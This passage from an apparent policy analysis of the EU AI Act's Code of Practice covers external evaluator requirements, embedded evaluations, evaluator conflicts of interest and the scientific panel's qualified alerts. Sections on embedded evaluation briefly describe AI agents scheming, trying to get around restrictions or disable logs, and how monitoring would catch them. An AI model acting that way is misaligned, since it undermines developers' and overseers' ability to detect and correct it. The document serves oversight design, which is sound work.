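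In other respects the final text is stricter. It dropped the grace period that would have postponed the duty until November 2025, and it doubled the length of the search it gives as an example. Under the third draft, a signatory could treat a fully open-source model as transparent enough to serve as a reference. The signatory now needs all the information that a full assessment would require. Outside testing remained the default throughout, and signatories had to justify any exemption.

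Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reported that large technology companies had lobbied the Commission to weaken the Code, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*. Comparing the drafts cannot show which changes resulted from lobbying.

### The dispute over mandatory assessment

Industry opposition was strong. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, several large providers had said they would not sign the second draft. After the third draft, a representative of CCIA, a technology lobby group, still complained to Euronews (2025) of "burdensome external risk assessments".

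*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, objected that mandatory external assessment went beyond the AI Act, because Recital 114 lets providers choose internal or external testing. This is a fair reading of the Act, since Article 55 gives outside evaluators no role. But the Code is voluntary, so a provider that prefers to test its models only in-house can decline to sign.

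The same paper warned that a mandate would use up limited resources without a clear benefit, because the science of evaluation was young, there were few expert assessors and nobody had settled how to establish whether an external test was valid. The grace period in the third draft was a response to the shortage of assessors, and the exemption for a failed search also addresses it. The doubts about validity have no such remedy, but they apply to a provider's own tests, such as cyber tests, as well as to an outsider's.

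The industry paper proposed that the Code merely encourage external assessment, and only if the model posed additional risks compared with existing models, the provider lacked sufficient expertise of its own, and the provider could find a qualified assessor. The final text comes close to this proposal by exempting similar models and providers that fail to find a qualified assessor. The main difference for a large AI company with a capable testing team is that the Code does not exempt providers for having strong experts of their own.

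Companies also worried about security and trade secrets. The second draft would have given evaluators "non-restrictive" access. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, another industry paper from the same register, contrasted this with existing practice, in which companies normally gave selected assessors access under strict security and confidentiality rules, and norms were still evolving. The paper suggested relying more on outside research, responsible disclosure and bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws). In response, the drafters specified that API access was sufficient after release and that companies could apply stricter criteria for more sensitive versions. They also confirmed that a provider could turn down an assessor who would not protect confidential information, even if nobody else qualified. This addresses the objection but creates a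 new weakness, because a provider that proposes very demanding confidentiality terms may reduce the number of evaluators willing to work with it.

Soder and Oueslati (2025) made the case for outside assessment by default in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, a paper from the European think tank interface. They argued that the profit motive and conflicts of interest make internal testing unreliable, citing scandals at Enron, Wirecard and Boeing. They considered the problem acute for AI models because testers have great discretion over their methods. They pointed out that EU law requires outside scrutiny of medical devices and machinery, and that very large online platforms face it every year even though the industry that assesses them is also young.

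The industry's point about validity is also the best objection to this comparison. A boiler inspector can apply an agreed pressure test, whereas an AI evaluator often has to design the test first. Outside evaluators still have the discretion that Soder and Oueslati identified, and under the Code the company selects them. Their argument is still a good reason to get a second opinion, since an outsider may choose different methods and has less to gain from the model's release.

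Soder and Oueslati also expected economic benefits. Start-ups that build on large models usually have too little bargaining power to demand assurances from the companies behind them, but they could learn from independent assessments how robust a model is. They would benefit only if the assessments were published, and under Measure 7.4, the evaluators' reports go to the AI Office, not to customers. Interface responded to the complaint that there are too few evaluators by arguing that a mandate would create demand and encourage new organisations to enter the market. It proposed an exemption only for providers that could not find a qualified assessor in a four-week search. The final text includes almost the same exemption, alongside the one for similar models. Interface also wanted the AI Office to run an accreditation scheme for evaluators, but the chapter does not provide for one.

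### Practice among signatories

Leading AI companies increasingly rely on outside evaluations, but the evaluators typically have limited model access, technical information and time. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the Code's requirements with the flagship models of eight developers. Four of these developers had signed the Safety and Security chapter. Two of their models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4, came out before the Code was published, so they cannot show how signatories apply it.

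GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the other two, came out after the duties on GPAI models began to apply in August 2025. In its system card for GPT-5, a public report on the model's safety testing, OpenAI named METR and Apollo Research, which both specialise in testing advanced models. It also named the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 described tests by the UK institute and Apollo Research.

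These documents show that outsiders tested the models, but they do not establish compliance with Appendix 3.5. The Code requires an evaluator or an exemption for each systemic risk. An organisation that studies deception by AI models, for example, might cover loss of control but not biological weapons. The AI Office can check compliance in the Model Report, which the public cannot see in full.

Under the chapter, a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) can qualify as an external evaluator if it is independent of the signatory and has the necessary expertise and security. Its tests would also have to meet the standards of Appendix 3, so an informal trial of a model before release might not be enough. AISI argues that state bodies have an advantage in assessing national security risks because they can draw on information and expertise that other evaluators lack. However,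 a signatory cannot count on such an institute being available. In its first year, AISI concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the most capable ones, so the provider of a less advanced model may have to find its evaluator elsewhere.

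## How the AI Office judges whether an evaluator is qualified and independent

Signatories to the Code commit to using "adequately qualified" independent evaluators, but the Code doesn't give anyone the job of certifying them. The signatory first judges whether an evaluator is qualified when hiring it, and the AI Office judges this for itself when checking the signatory's compliance. By then the model may already be on the market. A signatory therefore has good reason to want to know in advance whether the AI Office would consider its chosen evaluator qualified.

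In July 2026, less than three weeks before enforcement began, the AI Office proposed a system for scoring external evaluators.

### The workshop of July 2026

The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published on 12 June, gave experts nine days to apply for an online workshop on requirements for evaluators. Applicants needed experience with high-quality evaluations of GPAI models and their systemic risks, or a strong record of writing on the governance of such evaluations. The AI Office selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 of them took part on 15 July.

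The workshop covered only the evaluators that providers engage. The call excluded members of the scientific panel and the experts whom the Commission may appoint to test a model, because the Act sets separate requirements for them.

Many of the participants were presumably commenting on standards that the AI Office would later apply to their own organisations. This was hard to avoid because the field is so small that few other people could have judged whether the criteria were practical. But an evaluator that earns fees from AI companies has a reason to prefer a lenient test of financial independence, and one funded by donations might prefer a test that covers only fees.

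### What the AI Office wants to score

On 21 October 2026 the AI Office published a report on the workshop. The accompanying summary, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, outlines the criteria. To be qualified, evaluators should have both subject expertise and the skills needed to evaluate systemic risk. A virologist who has never tested a language model, for example, would lack those skills. To be independent, evaluators should be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

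These headings closely follow the Code, which already rules out dependence on the signatory in the same three respects. But "influence" may be broader than "dependence". For example, an evaluator that gets a tenth of its income from one AI company could probably survive without that money but might still be reluctant to lose it.

Operational influence is the hardest of the three to define. The Code makes evaluators rely on the provider for access and support, so the criterion can hardly forbid such reliance. It makes more sense to read it as barring the provider from choosing the tests, running them itself or deciding when the evaluator must stop.

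The European Commission reports that participants received the proposal well but raised questions and concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence, and the AI Office responded at the workshop and in the written report. The financial criteria understandably needed discussion, because a scoring system has to rank financial ties that create different pressures, such as a fee for one evaluation, a grant from a company's foundation, free computing credits and shares held by a member of staff.

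A score can record such differences of degree better than a pass or fail, but the result depends on how its parts are combined. If one evaluator gets 9 out of 10 for qualification and 3 for independence, and another gets 6 for both, a plain average would rate them equally. The Code requires evaluators to be both qualified and independent, so great skill should not make up for a close tie to the provider. A minimum score for each part would fit the Code better than an average.

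The AI Office said it aims to develop and communicate "(parts of)" such a scoring system, so it could keep some of the scoring confidential. That could make it harder for evaluators to gain points by making changes only on paper, but it would also leave signatories less certain about whom they can hire.

### The legal status of the criteria

The report expresses the AI Office's current views, which may change as the field develops. It does not set up the kind of accreditation scheme that the think tank interface had wanted, which would have let evaluators get official approval before approaching a provider. Companies could still hire an evaluator that scored badly, and the AI Office might not accept an evaluation even if the evaluator scored well.

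The criteria could still matter in practice, because the AI Office assesses whether providers comply with the Act. If a signatory hired an evaluator that clearly did not meet the criteria, the AI Office could argue that the signatory had not met its commitment under Appendix 3.5. The signatory could reply that compliance depends on the Code's wording, which the evaluator satisfied.

The criteria may also matter to providers that have not signed the Code. The European Commission links external evaluators to Article 55(1)(b) of the Act, which requires signatories and non-signatories alike to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The criteria cannot oblige a non-signatory to hire an outside evaluator, but a non-signatory that offered an outside evaluation as proof of compliance could expect the AI Office to ask similar questions about the evaluator.

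Strict criteria make it easier for a signatory to claim the exemption for those that search for an evaluator and fail to find one. If only two organisations could test a model for loss of control and the AI Office considered both too close to the industry, the model might get no outside test. The AI Office could reduce this problem by accepting an evaluator with a minor conflict of interest, provided the evaluator discloses the conflict and keeps the affected staff from working on the conclusions.

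### Why embedded evaluation has come up

The July criteria suit an evaluator that receives a model, tests it for some weeks and reports the results. In September 2026 the leaders of several frontier AI companies called for a closer arrangement, embedded evaluation, and committed themselves to it. Embedded evaluators have employee-like access to a company's internal systems, staff and documents.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a white paper published that month, explains the reasoning. Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, but some risks depend on how a company uses and governs its models internally. Suppose a company lets AI agents write code and manage training runs. An outsider with access to the model can test whether it sometimes tries to get around restrictions. The outsider also needs access to the monitoring system,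 the agents' permissions and the logs to judge whether anyone at the company would notice. GovAI adds that access inside the company can come with stronger security controls, which could ease concerns that outside testing might expose an unreleased model.

Embedded evaluation could come to matter under the Code because the Code requires state-of-the-art tests. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026 announced an online workshop for January 2027 to discuss the "current state of the art" in embedded evaluations. If the AI Office came to regard them as the state of the art for certain risks, it could expect more from a signatory that still offered only brief access through an interface. The Commission does not go that far in the call, but asks which risks suit embedded evaluation and which systems such evaluation would be unlikely to assess adequately.

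Applicants for the workshop submit proposals for how to conduct such evaluations. The AI Office selects participants based on these proposals and combines the submissions into a discussion document. It especially welcomes people who have conducted embedded evaluations, plan to do so soon or have published proposals. The workshop will also draw on providers' views.

### The open questions and three proposals

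The call names three documents as examples: the GovAI paper, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum is a network of evaluation organisations, and its document is an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Markus Anderljung and Stephen Casper co-wrote the GovAI paper and also signed the letter, so the proposals are not entirely independent.

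The AI Office asks what qualifications embedded evaluators would need beyond the baseline discussed in July, and how to count work that an evaluator cannot show because of a confidentiality agreement. Such work is difficult to score because the organisations with the most experience inside AI companies may have the least to show in public. Another open question is whether public qualification tiers could play a role, and whether a regulator such as the AI Office should award them, so an official grade for embedded evaluators is only an idea at present.

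The AI Evaluator Forum asks for the most access. It says evaluators should have the same relevant systems, data, tools and physical spaces as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, with exceptions for the sensitive data of customers and other third parties. They should also be able to speak candidly with staff one-to-one. GovAI suggests that assessments start with at least three areas: how internal AI agents are monitored, what security controls and permissions apply to those agents, and whether the models pursue the goals their developers intend (alignment). It wants these assessments to be continuous, whereas the AI Office leaves open whether they should be continuous, periodic or for a fixed term.

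Apollo Research proposes basing evaluations on the developer's own safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or falsify. The proposal concerns loss of control through scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer to pursue unintended goals. For example, a company might claim that its monitoring would catch an agent that tried to disable a log. The evaluator could then test that specific claim and would have a reason to request the relevant records.

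This approach could let an outsider examine the validity argument as well as the test scores. It works best when a company makes specific claims. It could miss risks that the company makes no claims about, so someone would also have to check whether the list of claims was complete. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that poorly designed outside assessment could overlook the most consequential ways harm arises. It cites as an example a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

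The proposals would make more information public than the Code does. GovAI recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to be free to publish their findings and evidence, subject to time-limited redaction to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. Intellectual property is a broad ground for redaction because a company could claim it for almost any detail of how it trains a model. The questions for the AI Office are therefore on what grounds a provider may redact or delay a report, for how long, and whether the report should indicate what is missing and whether it affects the conclusions. Readers who know that a redacted passage concerns the main finding can at least treat that finding with caution.

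Publishing a report does not ensure that anyone acts on it. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on development decisions, or if evaluators lack access or resources. The forum wants evaluators to have direct contact with company boards, and GovAI calls for clear escalation mechanisms, but none of these arrangements would let the evaluator veto a release.

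Long placements can also weaken an evaluator's independence. Someone who spends a year among a company's staff will learn more than a visitor, but may also come to share the staff's assumptions or hope to work there. The AI Office has suggested discussing cooling-off periods and the rotation of individual evaluators. Both would have drawbacks in a field with few specialists, because each new evaluator needs time to learn how the company works.

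### Money, careers and the limits of disclosure

How much independence criteria of this kind can secure may depend on how independent evaluators already are, and *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* offers some evidence on this. It traced the 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organisations behind them and found that 68% were internal. The outside evaluators were few, the same ones appeared across developers, and some received money from the developers they helped to evaluate. Much of the funding came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and it was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. The mapping relies on what evaluators and funders disclose, so it could miss other ties.

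Such funding doesn't prove that any result was biased. The best evidence that payment can affect judgement comes from financial auditing. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* cites empirical work which found that incentives of this kind systematically bias audit findings in management's favour. It also notes that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company whose accounts it was checking. To try to prevent this, the AI Evaluator Forum says in its letter that AI companies should not own or govern embedded evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that no payment should depend on the findings.

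In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that such rules miss less direct ties. The post describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities support evaluation organisations, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. It borrows a test from METR, one of the evaluators, which asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a conflict would trust METR's assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman applies the test to the whole structure, and so argues that it does not help much if particular donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles or particular employees have sold theirs.

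People involved in the forum responded by pointing to AEF-1, its standard for independent evaluations. The standard dates from 4 December 2025, according to the *Governance* page of Transluce, the non-profit that founded and chairs the forum. It consists of minimum conditions and a checklist, and the forum's letter presents it as an example of terms that could become standard practice. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, published on 3 December 2026, replies that AEF-1 itself has large gaps.

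The checklist's employment question covers only evaluation staff who simultaneously work for the provider or its direct competitors. Someone who left the company last month, has just finished consulting for it or is waiting for a job offer can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the journal PNAS, which treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. The post gives the example of an assessment of Anthropic in which one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, although the answer on simultaneous employment was "No". This information comes from METR's own disclosures page, so METR apparently did reveal the talks. The example shows a weakness in the checklist more than an attempt to hide anything.

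Another gap is that AEF-1 bars the provider from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly bar a rival from doing so. Anthropic invested in the AI company Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not disqualify Goodfire on that ground. The public announcements do not show that Anthropic controls Goodfire. As an alternative, Bak-Coleman cites a rule of two American heart associations that lets guideline panel members with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

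Bak-Coleman also criticises AEF-1 for letting donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In an invented example, a man leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and founds an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. The father has been asked to invest in the company. During the evaluation the sister, who still works at the company, offers her brother a well-paid job there. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of these conflicts. The standard contains a general duty to disclose potential conflicts, so an honest evaluator might report them anyway, but a checklist should not have to rely on the evaluator's honesty.

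These objections apply to the AI Office's scoring system, because its outline is also about the provider's influence. That description would not obviously cover a rival's investment or a donor's shares. The AI Office could ask explicitly about recent jobs, pending offers, rival investors and major donors, and it could require people with such ties to stay out of the final judgement, as the heart associations do. An outright ban on such ties might exclude much of the current field.

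Dependence on future access is harder to score. A company chooses its evaluators anew for each model, and an evaluator whose report is too critical may not be invited back. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address this. In its letter, the forum calls for protection against retaliation and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. These measures would help financially but would not oblige a company to invite the same evaluator again. Every evaluator that a provider selects has some incentive to avoid criticizing it, so a score could do little to distinguish between them.

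Changing who selects and pays the evaluators would address the incentive more directly. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, arguing that AI safety claims now rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they selected. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier AI companies. These teams would not depend on a company for their next contract, but their members might still hope to work there later.

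## The scientific panel and its qualified alerts

The Commission appoints the members of the scientific panel, unlike the evaluators that providers select. The panel can raise concerns about any GPAI model, whether or not the provider has signed the Code of Practice. But it has no power over providers. It needs the AI Office's help to obtain their confidential documents, and only the AI Office can act on its warnings.

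### Tasks and members

Under Article 68 of the Act (reproduced on ai-act-law.eu), the panel advises the AI Office. It alerts the AI Office to possible systemic risks at EU level, advises on which models should be classified as posing systemic risk, and helps develop methods and benchmarks for evaluating models. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce the rules on AI systems, can also ask for the panel's help. The AI Office decides whether to grant these requests, partly based on the panel's remaining capacity.

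The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) contains the detailed rules. Members serve renewable terms of two years. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries or of the other European Economic Area (EEA) countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Each of these countries should have one to three members, provided it has a qualified applicant and the panel still covers the necessary fields. If two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission must prefer the one from the underrepresented gender. Qualified applicants who don't get a seat go on a reserve list, from which the Commission can fill vacancies.

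Recruiting the first panel took almost a year. The Commission opened applications on 16 June 2025 (European Commission, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025) and closed them in September. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required applicants to have a doctorate or equivalent experience, and proven expertise in at least one of eight areas, including model evaluation, risk assessment, cyber offence, the security of providers' own systems and the measurement of training computation. Because the list covers both risk modelling and testing, the panel should have members who can question a provider's validity argument as well as its test scores.

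The European Commission announced the 60 appointments on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. According to the Commission's membership list, 49 members are nationals of EU or EEA countries, one more than the minimum of 48. Every EU and EEA country except Liechtenstein has at least one member. The other 11 members are from Australia, Canada, China, Egypt, Switzerland, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most members work in academia.

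Several members helped shape the arrangements the panel will advise on. Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald chaired groups that drafted the Safety and Security chapter of the Code, and Markus Anderljung co-wrote GovAI's proposal for embedded assessments. They know the subject well but may find it easier to see faults in how a provider applies the Code than in the Code itself.

The panel's late appointment left a gap in supervision. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission intended to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025, during the year before the Commission's full powers began, but the panel was not in place for the first ten months of that year.

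The members nominated the chair, Ó hÉigeartaigh, and the vice-chair, Moës. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission appoints both after the panel's recommendation. A special meeting on 9 October 2026 dealt with incidents in which developers had lost control of models. It also covered recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, and the difficulty of monitoring models.

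The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November, with some members joining online. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, members discussed the scope of the panel's initial work in five areas:

- evaluations;
- cyber risk;
- harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- loss of control.

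The AI Office presented its own priorities at the meeting and invited members to propose other topics.

### Independence from providers

Members must be independent of every provider of AI systems or GPAI models, so a tie to a small firm that sells recruitment software can matter as well as a tie to a leading AI developer. The implementing regulation bars members from working for a provider, or having a contract with one, during their term. This seems to cover only ties that could affect a member's independence, so a member can presumably still pay for a chatbot subscription. The version of the rule in the call for experts lacks this qualification and applies from the date of the application.

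The rule is harder to apply to someone who works for an evaluation organisation. If a provider pays the organisation to test its models, the organisation has a contract with the provider, but the employee may not. The regulation doesn't specify whether that employee is independent. The tie should at least become public, because members must declare their interests and the Commission must publish the declarations.

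The European Commission's declaration form covers the previous five years, a little longer than the 48 months that the journal PNAS uses. It asks about employment, consultancy, unpaid posts, roles in an organisation's decision-making, current investments, and research funding, including funding that went to the applicant's institution. Someone who left an AI company a year ago would have to declare the job but could still join the panel.

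The form defines close family as a person's partner, children and parents. This excludes siblings, such as the evaluator's sister in Bak-Coleman's invented example, who works at the company under evaluation. A panel member with such a sister might still have to declare the tie, because the regulation covers any interest that others may reasonably think compromises a member's independence.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts*, reported that the Commission significantly changed the panel's rules on conflicts of interest, internal procedures and transparency between an earlier draft and the final regulation.

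### Dependence on the Commission

Article 68 forbids members to take instructions from anyone, including the Commission. The panel otherwise relies heavily on the Commission, which selects the members, appoints the chair and can dismiss any member who breaks the rules on independence or confidentiality. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, run the panel's Secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure.

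Members receive pay only for tasks that the AI Office has requested and the Commission has appointed them to carry out. They can prepare an alert on their own initiative at any time, but without pay, apart from travel expenses and possibly subsistence. A salaried professor might manage this more easily than a freelance researcher.

These arrangements suit a body that exists to support the AI Office, which has to decide where it most needs advice. They work less well if members believe the AI Office has overlooked a danger. An independent warning would then be especially valuable, but the members would have to prepare it in their own time.

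### The grounds for an alert

The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to issue a qualified alert about a GPAI model if it has reason to suspect either of the following:

- The model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level (Article 90(1)(a)).
- The model meets the conditions in Article 51 for classification as a model with systemic risk (Article 90(1)(b)).

An alert about risk might concern a model that helps users attack electricity networks despite its safeguards. The panel would need to point to something specific about that model, since a general concern that AI is getting better at hacking would hardly count as concrete and identifiable. An alert about classification might concern a model whose developer appears to have passed the 10^25-operation threshold without notifying the Commission.

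The panel needs only "reason to suspect", so it doesn't have to prove that the risk exists. The alert must give the provider's point of contact, describe the relevant facts and explain the panel's reasons. It must also include any other information the panel considers relevant, such as evidence its members gathered themselves. The panel doesn't have to estimate a probability of harm or recommend a particular measure.

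### Votes and rules of procedure

The implementing regulation requires different levels of support for different steps. With 60 members, the numbers are as follows:

| Step | Members needed | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a hearing with stakeholders | 3 | The chair may ask the Secretariat to organise one |
| Authorise a request for a provider's information | 20, or one third | The AI Office assesses the request |
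| Issue a qualified alert | 31, or a simple majority | The AI Office decides whether to act |

An alert needs the support of a majority of all members, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. If only 40 members took part, 31 of them, or more than three-quarters, would have to vote in favour. The Commission justifies the majority requirement in the preamble to the regulation by citing the possible consequences of an alert for the provider.

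The panel must adopt rules of procedure, which can add more specific steps for alerts. The rules must cover voting, including voting by silence, in which a proposal normally passes unless someone objects before a deadline. Voting by silence could help busy part-time members make routine decisions, but it is less clear that it could produce the majority an alert requires.

The regulation requires the Secretariat to publish the panel's rules of procedure online. On 5 November 2026, the European Commission's web page on the panel had members' biographies and declarations but no rules of procedure. Uuk reported that the Advisory Forum, a separate body that represents industry, civil society and academia, adopted its rules on 16 November. Until the panel's own rules are public, outsiders can't tell whether an alert must go through steps beyond those in the regulation.

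### Requests for a provider's information

The most relevant evidence about a model may be in documents that only the provider has. The European Commission's *Recital 163* anticipates this problem and calls for a way to give the panel the information it needs. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the panel can ask the Commission to demand information from a provider. The implementing regulation sets out the steps:

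1. A member becomes rapporteur, the person who leads the work on a task. Two other members can assist as contributors.
2. At least 20 members authorise the rapporteur to make the request.
3. The rapporteur shows that the task would be impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary.
4. The AI Office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking account of the provider's trade secrets.
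5. If it approves the request, it may prepare a formal demand, which the Commission sends to the provider.
6. The AI Office gives the rapporteur secure access to the answers for a limited time. The rapporteur must first promise to use them only for the stated purpose and explain how the team will keep them confidential.

The AI Office can intervene at several points, including when a rapporteur is appointed. Panel members can't choose their own rapporteur, even for an alert they have decided to prepare themselves. Under Article 7 of the regulation, the Commission appoints the rapporteur in consultation with the chair, while Article 15 refers to an appointment by the Secretariat. The AI Office is part of the Commission and helps run the Secretariat, so it has a say under either provision. Without a rapporteur, even a unanimous panel has no formal way to request information from a provider.

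At the fourth step, the AI Office has two weeks from receiving the complete request to decide on it. It must give the panel reasons if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate. It regularly reports to the AI Board on the requests it has received and its decisions. Even after approving a request, the AI Office can withhold the provider's answers if it sees a foreseeable risk to data security or confidentiality.

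Only the rapporteur and the contributors may see the answers. An alert needs 31 votes, so even if all three support it, at least 28 members who haven't seen the answers must also vote for it. The rapporteur could presumably tell them whether the evidence supports the suspicion, but might not be able to show why. Members who distrust the rapporteur's judgement, or want to check it, would have good reason to abstain, and an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

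The restriction protects trade secrets, and a leak from a group of 60 would be hard to trace. The AI Office could reduce the problem by giving the whole panel a version without sensitive details, though the regulation doesn't require it.

The panel can also influence the AI Office's questions informally. After the October meeting, it contributed to the requests for information that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. This route is quicker if the two bodies agree on what to ask. The formal procedure matters more when they disagree, because the AI Office then has to explain a refusal.

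### From the alert to the AI Office's decision

The AI Office must provide a secure interface through which the panel can send, correct or withdraw an alert. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93, which allow it to demand information, evaluate the model and require the provider to take measures. If it decides not to, it must close the alert.

The AI Office's two weeks to decide start only when it has a complete alert, and a request for more information makes the alert incomplete. Suppose the panel sends an alert on 1 March and the AI Office asks for more information on 12 March. If the panel replies on 9 April, the alert becomes complete that day, and the AI Office has until 23 April to decide. The regulation doesn't limit how often the AI Office can ask for more information.

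If the AI Office asks the panel for evidence that only the provider has, the panel can't get it without a formal request, which needs a rapporteur, 20 members and the AI Office's own approval. The AI Office could instead treat the missing evidence as a reason to question the provider directly.

The regulation is also unclear about who should reply when the AI Office asks for more information about an alert. It allows the Office to ask "the requesting member", although an alert comes from the panel as a whole. The wording closely resembles the rule on information requests, where a single rapporteur makes the request. The regulation does not specify whether members must vote again if the reply substantially changes the alert.

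The AI Office must inform the AI Board before using its powers, but it doesn't need the Board's agreement at this stage. It must also tell the Board about any measure it takes. If the Office decides to act, the Secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise the Commission on the measures.

Recital 163 describes alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations, but the binding text is weaker. Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. The panel can therefore require the AI Office to consider its concerns and reach a decision, but not to investigate. A single letter demanding information from the provider would count as acting on the alert.

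### What the panel can learn by itself

The panel could issue some alerts without confidential information. Members can read published research and providers' safety reports, follow news of incidents, and test models on the market. If a member found a repeatable way to make a popular chatbot give detailed help with a biological weapon, the panel might have enough evidence for an alert about a concrete risk. However, that member might not have the legal protection that the Code offers to selected outside evaluators, because panel membership doesn't confer it.

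The panel could gather further evidence through hearings, inviting researchers who have studied a model, businesses that use it or the provider itself. But the regulation gives it no power to make anyone attend or answer questions, and the Secretariat must publish the hearing's conclusions and who took part. A provider's employee with damaging information might therefore prefer to contact the AI Office privately.

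Public evidence is much less useful for models that a company uses only internally, and for versions with few safeguards. It also rarely shows how much effort the testers put into elicitation, or why the provider considered the remaining risk acceptable. Signatories' Model Reports cover this, but the implementing regulation doesn't give panel members a right to see the reports. The panel may have the expertise to find a flaw in a provider's validity argument, but it would usually need the AI Office's help to read the argument in full.

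The panel can partly make up for this by issuing an alert early. An alert doesn't require a rapporteur, and the panel has to show only a reasonable suspicion. It could therefore describe a worrying pattern in public evidence and ask the AI Office to find out whether the provider's internal tests show the same pattern. The alert would need 11 more supporters than an information request, and the AI Office might ask the panel for more evidence before deciding.

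The Commission can give individual panel members much better access to a model by appointing them to evaluate it on the Commission's behalf. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to appoint panel members without an open call. If the appointment might affect a member's impartiality in an existing panel task, the Commission must take the member off that task. The panel could then lose the help of the person who knows most about the model.

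### Explaining and publishing a closed alert

The implementing regulation makes the AI Office less accountable for closing an alert than for refusing to ask a provider for information. The Office must give reasons when it refuses an information request or a national authority's request for help, but it doesn't have to explain why it closed an alert that at least 31 experts supported. The regulation also requires regular reports to the AI Board about information requests, but not about closed alerts.

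The AI Office could still explain its decision voluntarily, and it would have good reason to. If the panel knew that an alert had failed because the evidence was weak, it could look for better evidence and submit a second alert about the same model, which the regulation doesn't prevent. Without an explanation, members might spend months collecting evidence on the wrong point.

Whether an alert must be published is less clear. The Secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations on its tasks under Article 68(3), unless this would reveal trade secrets, other confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests. An alert could count as an opinion, since warning the AI Office about systemic risks is one of those tasks. But the European Commission's call for experts lists opinions, recommendations and qualified alerts separately, which suggests that the duty doesn't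 cover alerts.

There are good reasons to keep some alerts secret, at least for a time. An alert about a dangerous capability could show attackers how to use it, and an unfounded alert could harm a company's business. These reasons apply more to some parts of an alert than to others. The AI Office could publish the number of alerts it has received and closed without naming a model, so that people could see whether it ever acts on alerts.

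A provider might not see the panel's working papers either. If the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, the provider can ask to see the file, but the 2026 regulation excludes the scientific panel's internal documents from this right. The Commission can still disclose information it needs to prove an infringement. The exclusion lets panel members discuss a suspicion frankly, but may make it harder for a provider to understand how the case against it began.

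Neither the Commission's page on the panel nor its account of the November meeting mentions a qualified alert. This suggests the panel had not issued one by then, but alerts may remain confidential, so the omission doesn't rule one out.

### Alerts about classification

Four provisions of the Act connect alerts to classification and evaluation, and they don't fit together neatly.

| Provision | What it allows | Alerts it refers to |
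|---|---|---|
| Article 51(1)(b) | The Commission classifies a model as equivalent to those with high-impact capabilities | Any qualified alert |
| Article 52(4) | The Commission designates a model using the criteria in Annex XIII | Alerts about a concrete risk |
| Article 90(1) | The panel issues an alert | Alerts about a concrete risk or about classification |
| Article 92(1)(b) | The AI Office investigates the risks of a model with systemic risk | In particular, alerts about a concrete risk |

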